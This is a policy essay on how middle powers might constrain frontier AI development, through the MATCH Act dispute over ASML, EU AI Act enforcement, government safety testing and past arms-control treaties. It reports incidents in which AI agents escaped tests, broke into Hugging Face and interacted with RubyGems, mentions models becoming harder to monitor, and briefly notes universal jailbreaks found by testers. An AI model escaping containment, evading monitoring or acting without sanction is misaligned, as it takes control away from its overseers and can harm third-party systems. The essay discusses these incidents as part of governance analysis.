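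The bill covers every DUV immersion machine, including older ones that the Dutch still allow ASML to sell. It also applies to foreign goods with any American content, goods made with American technology, and goods containing chips that were probably designed or made with that technology. Almost any modern machine contains such a chip.

The policy would also be to refuse licences for servicing (repairs, software updates, training and remote diagnosis) at advanced Chinese chip factories and at any site belonging to Huawei or several other named companies. An ally could get the American controls lifted by adopting equivalent ones, but the Commerce Department would have to restore them if the ally later weakened its rules. The Dutch government could therefore keep its formal authority over licences only if it used that authority as the United States wanted.

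The bill's drafters do say that the best outcome would be a diplomatic agreement with incentives for allies. China has also objected to the bill. In July, when senators were reportedly preparing to add it to the annual defence bill, China's embassy warned of damage to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

The Dutch have openly opposed US efforts to curb ASML's exports. A foreign ministry spokesperson called measures that reach across borders "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that further limits would only make Chinese rivals develop their own tools faster. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands would not be dictated to, and said the cabinet was preparing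 for the US bill to pass (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

The Dutch parliament then wrote to American lawmakers, warning that they could undermine the technological lead they want to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the MATCH Act extremely unwise at a press appearance with French President Emmanuel Macron on 2 December. Two days later he announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026).

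None of this had worked by 5 December, though Congress had not yet voted. According to Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026), a vote was expected in mid-December, and the bill had almost no chance of being defeated while it remained tied to the defence budget. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, complained that allies should discuss export controls rather than impose them on one another. The White House replied that the bill was Congress's initiative, according to a senior European official cited in 葉's Taiwanese news report *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (2026). That answer leaves European governments with nobody in the administration to bargain with.

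ASML would survive the loss of its sales to China. China accounts for about 20% of its expected sales in 2026, down from nearly a third the year before. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of sales are at risk, and 葉 cites an estimate from the bank JPMorgan that the bill could cut revenue in 2028 by 10%. Meanwhile, demand for AI chips has raised the company's quarterly sales to a record €11.7 billion. This makes American pressure easier to bear, but it also makes ASML more dependent on the AI boom that a restraint agreement would try to slow.

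### Pax Silica

The United States has also invited its suppliers to join Pax Silica, a group the State Department launched in December 2025 to make the supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals less dependent on China. According to Tom's Hardware's *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win*, the first signatories were the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. India, Sweden, the United Arab Emirates and others followed.

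The Netherlands took part from the start but did not sign until June 2026, when Sjoerdsma went to Washington, where he also lobbied against the MATCH Act. Signing did not get ASML an exemption, since reports that senators would add the bill to the defence package came only weeks later. The EU attended the founding summit as a guest. The Elcano Royal Institute thinks Washington prefers to deal with European countries one at a time, and that Europe's lack of a common chip policy makes this easier.

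The declaration is not binding and creates no new export rules. It still matters to a middle-power coalition because Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands have tied their most valuable industries to an American project for expanding AI. According to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*, signatories get a "concierge" service to help them buy American AI products. Members could legally sign a restraint agreement as well, though the draft US letter on conflicting memberships suggests Washington might make them choose between the two.

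### Could the suppliers act together?

Liu (2026) argues in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* that small groups of states can gain collective bargaining power by combining their positions in the supply chain. For AI chips, the natural group is the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Together they would have far more power than the Dutch had alone, but also more to lose.

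They would easily meet the condition on substitutes, at least for a few years. The United States has some alternatives: Micron makes high-bandwidth memory, Intel makes advanced chips, and TSMC has a factory in Arizona. But all three use ASML's machines and Japanese materials. Canon has worked for years on stamping patterns onto wafers instead of printing them with light, but has not found stamps that last. *The Closing Window* notes that new chip-making processes have taken decades to mature.

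China has long been preparing to do without foreign chip-making equipment. Yadav and Advani cite a December 2025 report that it had built a prototype EUV machine, though one not yet fit for commercial use. The first serious use of a chokepoint also encourages customers to find other suppliers. Liu writes that when Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea responded by developing its own suppliers. A coalition should therefore expect to be able to use this kind of leverage only once.

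It is harder to judge whether a cut-off would hurt the leading power more than the suppliers. If new chips stopped arriving, a good part of American companies' current spending on data centres would be wasted. The United States might lose more money, but it has a much larger economy, and chips are among the main exports of Taiwan and South Korea. The suppliers would also lose money if the cut-off worked, because fewer frontier models would be trained and demand for their products would fall.

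Timing makes their position worse, because ASML would lose sales at once while American data centres might not be affected for more than a year. Only Taiwan and South Korea could reduce the supply of finished chips quickly, so a coalition that wanted its restrictions to affect the United States first would need both countries.

Taiwan and South Korea are also among the countries most exposed to American retaliation, so the group probably could not withstand American pressure long enough for its controls to have much effect. Taiwan relies on American weapons and the hope of American help to deter a Chinese invasion, and South Korea relies on American troops to deter North Korea. Neither government seems likely to risk that protection to limit AI training unless it already believes the training threatens its survival. Japan, Germany and the Netherlands would find a confrontation less dangerous,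 but without Taiwanese and Korean help they would have to hold out for longer.

The group would be stronger in a narrower dispute. If Tokyo and The Hague both refused to match the MATCH Act's ban on servicing, the Commerce Department would have to enforce it against ASML, Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon at the same time. The United States would have much less at stake than its lead in AI, so it would have more reason to compromise. The suppliers could also start replacing American components, as some former US officials feared. A European light source would take many years to develop, but it would weaken the American veto, and work on it could begin without anyone cutting off supplies.

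These countries have already used much of their power over China on Washington's behalf. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine there. Their remaining leverage is mostly older machines, materials and servicing, which a coalition could offer to keep supplying if China accepted limits on AI. The MATCH Act would make that offer almost impossible, because the Dutch could not promise repairs that American law barred ASML from making. If the coalition wants something to trade with Beijing, it has a strong interest in the bill's defeat.

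The five countries could also use the supply chain without cutting anyone off, by keeping a shared register of EUV machines, the AI chips made with them and the data centres that buy the chips. *The Closing Window* judges that tracking new AI chips is considerably easier than finding those already sold, because so few factories make them. The parties to a later treaty could use the register to check whether a state was hiding computing power. American officials who worry about chips smuggled to China might even welcome it.

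Rapid growth in computing power is a reason to start such a register early. If the world's computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, chips made in the next year will account for 60% of the total a year from now, and chips made in the next two years will account for 84% of the total two years from now. Inspectors would still have to look for older chips, but these would matter less each year. The hardest part might be persuading TSMC and its customers to share sales figures that they regard as trade secrets. A government could make sharing them a condition of an export licence.

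## Markets, regulation and safety testing as sources of influence

Most middle powers have no company like ASML or TSMC, so they cannot use controls on chip-making equipment. But they have customers whom AI companies want to reach. A few also have public testing bodies that the companies respect, or good enough relations with both the United States and China to host talks.

### What Europe requires of the most capable models

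The EU AI Act of 2024 applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the European Commission. The company must document the model, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. The Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the Californian figure that Schwab and colleagues use to mark the frontier. The developer of a model with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

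A voluntary Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance another way. The commitments, listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, include writing a safety framework and reporting on each model to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, before the model goes on the market.

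One commitment comes close to a limit on development. Signatories must set criteria for acceptable risk. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes the detailed measure, which lets them go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they determine that the systemic risks are acceptable. In principle, a company could have to stop a training run. But the company writes and applies the criteria itself, so the AI Office would need strong evidence of its own to overrule a decision to continue.

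A 2026 amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed other parts of the Act. *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives the dates for high-risk systems and the new ban.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material (added by the amendment) |
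| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring (postponed from August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products (also postponed) |

The delay did not affect the rules that matter most for frontier AI. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted during the negotiations that the proposal would not change the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

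### Four months of enforcement

The European Commission can now demand information, require access to a model for testing, order a company to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the fine could reach $1.5 billion. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing to answer an information request is enough for a fine.

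The European Commission plans to use its formal powers only when technical discussions with a company fail. Under the Commission's *Article 93*, it can request measures to reduce a systemic risk if its own evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Evaluating models requires skilled staff, and the responsible unit had 36 people when the powers began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The advocacy group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff by 2030.

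The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests covered security, independent testing and monitoring after release. By then, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was high time for developers to get their advanced models under control, and mentioned recalls as an option in extreme cases. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) considers it new for the Commission to raise a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

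*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. An open letter to EU leaders that month urged the Commission to go beyond questions and use evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. The letter also warned that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

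The Commission already has one apparent breach to act on. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software repository. A fine would not slow AI development much, but it would show that the Commission is willing to penalise a leading American company.

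### Models that nobody sells

A model can be dangerous before it goes on sale. Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that OpenAI's own report on the Hugging Face break-in attributed the broadest confirmed role to a research model the company used only internally. Euronews also asked, in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), whether the EU AI Act covers models that escape from testing.

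The Commission says the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, is less sure. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around placing products on the market, and says there is no clear consensus about models still in testing. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that companies may not have to report future ones.

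According to Pistillo, if the Act covers a model because the company will sell it in Europe, some duties also apply during development. It is still unclear whether the Act covers a model that a company only uses internally. He suggests that internal use can bring a model under the Act unless the company developed and uses it solely for scientific research. Research and testing before any internal use would arguably remain outside the Act.

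The Act is weakest in the case that matters most for a halt to superintelligence, where a company builds a very capable model and uses it only to speed up its own AI research. The company could argue that the research exemption applies. Even if it lost that argument, a recall would achieve nothing, because the model was never on the market. The Commission would have to rely on fines, which it could collect more easily from a company that still wanted to sell other products in Europe.

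### When a European rule travels

European rules sometimes change what companies do elsewhere, but a market large enough to spread an inexpensive requirement around the world can still be far too small to impose a halt. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company earns 10 from Europe, and a new safety measure costs 2 if the company applies it to every copy of its model or 4 if it maintains a separate European version. The company will apply the measure everywhere. If the EU instead admits only companies that stop training larger models, and stopping would cost this company 100, it will leave Europe and lose 10.

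Schwab and colleagues summarise a dispute about how often companies will find it cheaper to follow AI rules worldwide than only in the EU. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, companies rebuilt their data systems and then had little reason to keep weaker ones elsewhere. Christoph argues that AI rules are easier to confine to Europe, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and give the full paperwork only to its European customers. Iradukunda replies that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so a signatory will find it cheaper to follow them worldwide. Christoph partly agrees, because frontier rules might eventually require changes to the model, but thinks the EU would have to specify them early.

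Iradukunda's argument is stronger for the safety chapter, since a company that evaluates a model for Europe has evaluated it for everyone. It is harder to tell how much the Code has added. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter went far beyond industry practice. But Anthropic and OpenAI had published their own safety frameworks in 2023, and California now requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks, including those from internal use.

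Companies have also withheld products. In 2024 Meta kept new models that could process images out of the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation, and Apple delayed its AI features there. These disputes were mainly about data protection and competition law. In 2023 Italy's privacy regulator restricted ChatGPT, and OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks. OpenAI was eager to return, and it added clearer privacy notices and a way for people to object to the use of their data. It did not stop training models.

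The US government has pushed back against European technology rules more broadly. In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the United States would not accept foreign governments increasing pressure on American technology companies. That spring, the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to argue against the draft Code. In August Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered discriminatory. The chip threat is serious for Europe, which needs American processors for the AI data centres it wants to build.

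American pressure did not stop the Code, and the 2026 amendment kept the duties on frontier models. But the Commission has not yet used those duties to impose a heavy burden on an American company, so nobody knows whether they would survive a determined American response.

### How far twenty sets of rules match

The EU would have more influence if other middle powers set the same conditions. In the example above, a larger group might raise the company's potential loss from 10 to 25. The company still would not agree to a halt, but it would accept more demanding tests or a longer delay before release.

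Schwab and colleagues looked at how close these countries already are. They read the laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, and recorded rules on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting, as well as where a jurisdiction had none. Their figures are from 30 July 2026.

| What they counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Jurisdictions active in at least three of the four areas | 16 of 20 |
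| Jurisdictions with at least one provision in every area | 11 of 20 |
| Jurisdictions with more than one provision in every area | 5 of 20 |
| Binding instruments that never define general-purpose AI | About three-quarters |
| Governance bodies whose mandates predate general-purpose AI | About four-fifths |

They conclude that most of these jurisdictions cover similar topics but differ in how binding their rules are, and usually rely on strategies or guidance that companies can ignore. Binding duties usually fall on those who deploy or buy AI rather than those who build it. Prohibitions are nearly four times as likely to address how a system is used as what it can do, so enforcement usually comes only after harm has occurred.

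This is a poor basis for an agreement on restraint, which has to identify dangerous models before anyone misuses them. If one country regulates a bank's use of AI and another regulates the training of a model, they would have to agree on which models to test and who must submit them before they could recognise each other's tests. Kenya and Nigeria offer places to start, since they are drafting some of the sample's most demanding duties on developers. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close many gaps at home before they agree internationally on which capabilities to prohibit.

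A count of provisions cannot show whether anyone obeys them, and one strong law may matter more than ten weak ones. But the study makes it harder to claim that a common middle-power regime already exists. It also found that almost none of these jurisdictions' evaluation bodies have the power to act on their results.

### Testing by invitation

The UK AI Security Institute is one of the most respected government testers, but it too depends on companies inviting it to test their models. The British government founded it in 2023, around the time of the first global AI safety summit, where leading companies agreed to let governments test models before release. The institute arranges access with each company separately. Its researchers may get early access to a model through a private connection, and sometimes get a version with the safeguards removed so they can measure what the model could do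 if someone bypassed them.

In December 2025 the institute's researchers reported that they had found "universal jailbreaks", methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, in every system they had tested. They also saw progress, as finding such a method took experts about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. A government that runs its own tests can also learn about failures like the unsanctioned actions of July 2026 without waiting for a company to report them.

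No British law obliges a company to take part in the testing. A company that refuses may look bad, and the institute can still test its model as an ordinary user, but only once the model is publicly available. In April 2024, several months after the summit, Politico reported that most of the companies had yet to provide the early access the government expected. Cooperation later improved, but the companies still decide what the testers see and when.

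Parliament could require companies to have the institute test a model before they sell it in Britain, but an American company could still train the model and use it in the United States. A compulsory rule might also make companies more guarded. They can now get the institute's expert advice without worrying that it will fine them, which probably encourages them to share more.

The institute also works with counterparts abroad through what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its founders in 2024 were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. They share testing methods and run joint exercises. In the first exercise, they all tested Llama 3.1, a Meta model that anyone could download, partly to learn whether different institutes would get comparable results.

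Membership in the network does not entitle a country to another member's confidential results or to unreleased models. A Canadian or Kenyan tester still has to negotiate with the developer. The shared evaluation planned in the middle powers' Paris declaration will face the same access problem. The Chinese government is also not among the network's founders, though a halt would need tests that both great powers believed.

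Safety testing can support a limit on development but cannot enforce one. In a conditional agreement, it may be most useful as a source of evidence. Members could agree in advance that certain results, such as a model repeatedly evading its operators' control, would trigger joint action. They would also need to decide how to respond if a company withheld its model, because the company could otherwise avoid the trigger by refusing the test.

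### Singapore between the two sides

Singapore has little power to punish anyone, which may help it bring American and Chinese experts together. In April 2025 it hosted more than 100 researchers and officials from eleven countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and leading Chinese institutions such as Tsinghua University. The following month, the organisers published the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities.

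The Consensus divides safety research into assessing the risks of an AI system, building systems that people can trust, and keeping control of them after deployment. It doesn't bind any government or limit training. It aims to identify research that rivals could share without giving up an advantage. Two competing companies may both want to know how to detect a dangerous failure, much as competing aircraft makers both benefit from safer air travel.

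The Atlas Institute (2025) argues that Singapore is a place where experts from around the world can meet without triggering geopolitical tensions, though it doubts that other countries could copy the whole model. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) proposes a more general theory, in which "swing states" between the United States and China gain influence because outsiders cannot easily see how AI systems work. If neither side can check the other's claims, a third party may be useful to both.

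A trusted host could do things that the AI Office would find difficult. It could test inspection equipment with American and Chinese engineers present, and keep confidential data that neither government would give directly to the other. After an accident, it could give the two sides a private way to explain what had happened. Companies and governments would speak more freely to a host that had no power to fine them. The EU can still convene people. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in September that she would bring leading AI developers together to discuss how to pace the technology, but she would be inviting companies that her officials were investigating.

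Hosting a meeting doesn't guarantee a result. Singapore also hosted the 2018 summit between Trump and the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un, who promised to work towards denuclearisation but kept his weapons. Singapore's neutrality is also limited by its membership of the American-led Pax Silica group. If Washington made members choose sides, Beijing might stop trusting Singapore as a host. *Brokerage in the Black Box* warns that staying non-aligned has become harder because countries depend on dense networks of trade, technology and finance.

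Middle powers can convene talks that help the great powers agree on a limit to AI development and verify compliance, but convening does not let them enforce limits on development, or even conditions on sale. Such talks would help a good deal if each great power were willing to stop when the other did, but very little otherwise.

### Leicht's objection

Leicht thinks advocates of AI safety have misunderstood what middle powers can do. When they campaign for European regulation, UN "red lines" and a treaty, they assume that smaller countries can change how American companies develop AI. He thinks this assumption was always doubtful and has become untenable. If a European rule seriously burdened developers, they would enlist the US government and use their own economic leverage to avoid it.

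Leicht argues that "the heyday of governing the US from outside its borders is over," partly because political resistance now starts earlier. Officials could once write technology rules quietly, and companies would build compliance into their routines before politicians took much notice, which helped the GDPR to last. AI now gets far more political attention. Leicht expects even a Democratic administration to be reluctant to let Europeans regulate American AI companies.

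He also thinks the campaigns do harm, because they force American supporters of AI safety to deny that they want to import European rules and make advocates in middle powers less credible at home. He would rather advocates helped these countries resist misuse of AI and avoid economic decline. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) similarly argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adopting frontier AI well.

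He concedes that the Code's safety chapter is a very effective tool for carrying out the Act, but doubts that it adds enough to California's law to justify the effort. He was writing before the Commission could enforce its rules, though. The Commission has since questioned developers about incidents in a way that no other middle power could. A second regulator is also useful if the first comes under political pressure. If the developers' answers lead companies to contain their test agents better, people outside Europe benefit too.

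Politics has also shifted since he wrote. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a pause so that safety research could catch up, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres. Political attention can therefore create demand for restraint as well as resistance to foreign rules, and restraint is harder to dismiss as a European idea when American executives ask for it.

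This reply does not refute Leicht's main claim, which is about truly burdensome rules. An executive who supports a pause in general may still fight an order from Brussels that applies only to one company, and a Congress worried about AI may prefer to write its own law. Answering questions and filing reports is a very small burden for a frontier developer, so Leicht's prediction will face a real test only if the Commission orders an American company to withdraw its best model and the White House takes the company's side.

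## What treaties made without the great powers have achieved

Leicht doubts that smaller states can enforce burdensome rules on American companies. Many supporters of a middle-power agreement think a treaty can work less directly, by making an activity so disreputable that even governments that refuse to sign begin to avoid it. Groups of smaller states have tried this with treaties on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, and have also set up an international criminal court by treaty. The United States, China and Russia have not ratified any of the four treaties, so the record is a fair test of whether a norm can restrain a state that never accepted it.

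### How a norm might reach a non-party

In *Norms without the great powers* (2017), the political scientist Adam Bower made the fullest case that treaties can achieve results without the great powers. He studied the landmine ban and the International Criminal Court. He treats power as partly social, because it includes the ability to shape what others consider acceptable. A large group of weaker states can use that kind of power by writing a rule into law. A review of the book in E-International Relations places it in a longer debate, in which opinion has moved from favouring weak rules that include everyone towards favouring strong rules with incomplete membership.

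Bower's *Entrapping Gulliver* traces American landmine policy over 25 years and describes a process it calls "rhetorical entrapment". A government that wants to look humane says it shares a treaty's aim but needs an exception. Critics hold it to that aim and challenge its reasons for the exception. To keep its answer credible, the government narrows the exception, pays for research into alternatives and adjusts its military doctrine. Eventually, its forces stop buying the weapon and planning around it. The process depends on officials who have to answer critics, so it should work better on Washington than on Beijing or Moscow.

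Treaties can also create pressure through alliances and finance. A member that hosts foreign troops can refuse to let them store or move the banned weapon on its territory. Banks and pension funds in member states can refuse to lend to manufacturers or hold their shares, wherever the companies are based.

Treaties can easily get too much credit for what states do. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states mostly sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway, so good compliance is weak evidence that a treaty changed what they did. A great power that has not joined a treaty may likewise give up a weapon because its generals no longer want it, not because of the treaty.

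### Landmines

The Mine Ban Treaty forbids members to use, make, store or transfer antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or touches them. It does not ban anti-tank mines. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December 1997. The treaty took effect in 1999. It now has 162 members, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) by MAG, a charity that clears mines.

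Landmine Monitor (2025), an annual survey for the campaign behind the ban, reports that 94 members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million mines. More than fifty countries once made antipersonnel mines. The Monitor still lists twelve as producers, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be actively making or developing them. Legal trade had almost stopped before the treaty and has stayed rare, though Iran recently advertised mines for export. The members furthest behind are Greece, which missed its 2008 deadline for destroying its stocks, and Ukraine, which missed its 2010 deadline. Both still hold some mines.

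The mine ban has reduced casualties, but part of that gain has been lost. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants of war fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to about nine a day in 2013, but have since risen to about 19 a day. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 6,929 casualties for 2025. More than a quarter were in Myanmar, which never joined the ban and where both the army and its opponents lay mines. Many armed groups also build their own mines, which a ban on factories cannot prevent.

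American landmine policy is the best place to look for a treaty's effect on a non-party. The Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines* describes several changes in that policy.

| Date | US policy on antipersonnel mines |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Stops exports |
| 1997 | Stays out of the treaty, citing the defence of South Korea |
| 2004 | Gives up the goal of joining, but promises to stop using mines that never switch themselves off |
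| 2014 | Stops making and buying mines, and rules out using them except in Korea |
| January 2020 | Allows production, and use in future conflicts anywhere |
| June 2022 | Restores most of the 2014 limits |
| Late 2024 | Sends mines to Ukraine |
| December 2025 | Drops the geographic limits again |

Up to 2014, US conduct fits Bower's account well. The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty but came close to complying with it. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, notes that the country used antipersonnel mines in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002. It also made no new ones and paid more than any other country to clear them.

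But the US armed forces had their own reasons to lose interest in mines. Congress's auditors reported in 2002 that commanders in the 1991 Gulf War had been reluctant to use them, partly because they slowed and endangered their own troops. In Afghanistan and Iraq the Americans mostly fought insurgents, who seldom attack in the massed formations that minefields are meant to stop. The export ban came five years before the treaty, so the treaty cannot have caused it, though the same campaigners helped bring about both. In Korea, where American generals thought they needed mines, the United States kept them. The United States was already giving up mines, and the treaty probably made it do so faster and more completely.

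US policy quickly reversed again on 2 December 2025, when Pete Hegseth, the head of what is now called the Department of War, removed all geographic limits on mines and let regional commanders decide when to use them. Yet the interim policy from the Department of War (2025) still rules out mines that stay dangerous indefinitely. Every mine must destroy itself within 30 days and have a backup that deactivates it. In some respects this is stricter than the 1996 protocol on mines, which the United States has accepted, so thirty years of argument seem to have had some lasting effect. This restriction also gives up the least military advantage, because a self-destructing mine can still block an advancing army.

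In March 2026 American forces apparently scattered mines across a residential area near Shiraz, Iran. Experts said this was the first American use of landmines in more than two decades (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Photographs showed anti-tank mines, which the Mine Ban Treaty doesn't ban.

American opponents have objected to how the treaty was made as well as to its content. *The Ottawa Mine Ban Convention* (Groves and Bromund, 2010), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that the ban would weaken the defence of Korea and that the process undermined responsible diplomacy and American sovereignty. A coalition that writes an AI treaty without the United States should expect the same objection to the process, even from American officials who might accept some of the limits.

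### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters small bombs over a wide area. Some of these bombs fail to explode and then act like mines. The 2008 convention that bans these weapons had 111 members and 12 further signatories in 2025, according to Cluster Munition Monitor (2025). By the end of 2023, members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, about 1.5 million munitions containing 179 million small bombs.

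The Convention on Cluster Munitions offers the best evidence that financial pressure can extend a treaty's norm to countries that haven't joined. Eleven members have passed laws against investing in companies that make the weapons. ST Engineering of Singapore, which is outside the convention, said in 2015 that it had stopped making them. Textron, the last American manufacturer, announced in 2016 that it would stop too, citing falling orders and a difficult political climate. A few months earlier, the Obama administration had held up deliveries to Saudi Arabia after reports that Saudi forces had used cluster munitions in civilian areas of Yemen. Investors were therefore one influence among several, and probably not the largest.

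Counts of investment in cluster-munitions manufacturers can be misleading. PAX, a Dutch peace group, found 166 financial institutions with $31 billion invested in these companies in 2017, and 88 with $9 billion in 2018. Most of the fall occurred because Textron and another American company left the business and were dropped from PAX's list, not because investors sold shares. To satisfy investors, the South Korean conglomerate Hanwha moved its cluster-munitions business into a separate company in 2020, but that company kept making the weapons.

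The war in Ukraine then created new demand for cluster munitions. The United States announced at least seven transfers to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2025). Britain, Canada and Spain, all members of the convention, distanced themselves from the decision, but the shipments continued. German broadcasters reported in 2024 that some came from an American depot in Germany, which is also a member and did not block them. According to Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026* (2026), the State Department told Congress in August 2026 about a proposed delivery of nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) lists the United States and Turkey as countries planning to send such weapons to Ukraine.

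Manufacturers have also returned. Mines Action Canada lists nine countries with new production, including Poland, Romania, South Korea, China and Russia. Israel, whose last known manufacturer had stopped by 2020, resumed production under a three-year contract with the US Defense Department, and there are signs that the United States intends to restart production too. Investors could discourage companies from making a weapon when few armies were buying it, but they have had much less influence since governments started ordering it again.

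### The nuclear-weapons ban

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons forbids members to develop, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to host another country's. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt it, and it took effect in January 2021 after fifty had ratified it. By late 2025 it had 74 members. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the negotiations or has joined. No NATO country has joined, nor have Japan and South Korea, which rely on American nuclear protection.

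The ban required few changes from the countries that joined, because nearly all of them had already renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. South Africa had built its own bombs and Kazakhstan had inherited Soviet ones, but both members had got rid of them by 1995. The nuclear-armed states have meanwhile expanded their programmes. ICAN, which won the Nobel Peace Prize for its work on the treaty, estimates that they spent just over $100 billion on nuclear weapons in 2024, about 11% more than the year before. The treaty did lead some investors to act. ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, said in 2018 that it would sell its shares in companies involved in making nuclear weapons, but the governments that buy from those companies kept buying.

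Supporters put more hope in public opinion. Stephen Herzog, Jonathon Baron and Rebecca Davis Gibbons ran a survey experiment with 1,219 Americans in 2019. Roughly two-thirds of those given no arguments against the treaty favoured joining it, but support was lower among those who read the US government's objections. In a similar survey by the same researchers in Japan, about 75% favoured joining.

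A Dutch survey by Michal Onderco and colleagues, published in 2021, bears more directly on conditional agreements. Respondents were much more willing for the Netherlands to join the nuclear ban treaty alongside NATO allies or the nuclear-armed states than to join it alone. Voters therefore seem to favor the same condition that diplomats do, which is encouraging for a treaty whose main duties take effect only once others join, but less so for the hope that one country's signature will lead others to sign.

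All three surveys measured whether people wanted their country to join, not whether the treaty had made anyone more opposed to nuclear weapons. Few people choose a government on this issue, and Japan has not joined even though 75% of respondents there wanted it to.

### The International Criminal Court

The Rome Statute of 1998 set up a court in The Hague to try people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The court began work in 2002 and had 125 member states in 2025. Unlike the weapons bans, the statute covers some citizens of countries that have not joined, because it allows the court to prosecute anyone for crimes committed on a member's territory.

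The United States saw the International Criminal Court as a threat to its soldiers. A 2002 law authorised the president to use force to free Americans held by the court. The Bush administration persuaded about a hundred governments to promise never to hand Americans over to it, and cut military aid to some that refused. The United States later came to value the court without joining it, at least when the court pursued people from other countries. It allowed the UN Security Council to refer atrocities in Darfur to the court in 2005, and voted to refer Libya in 2011.

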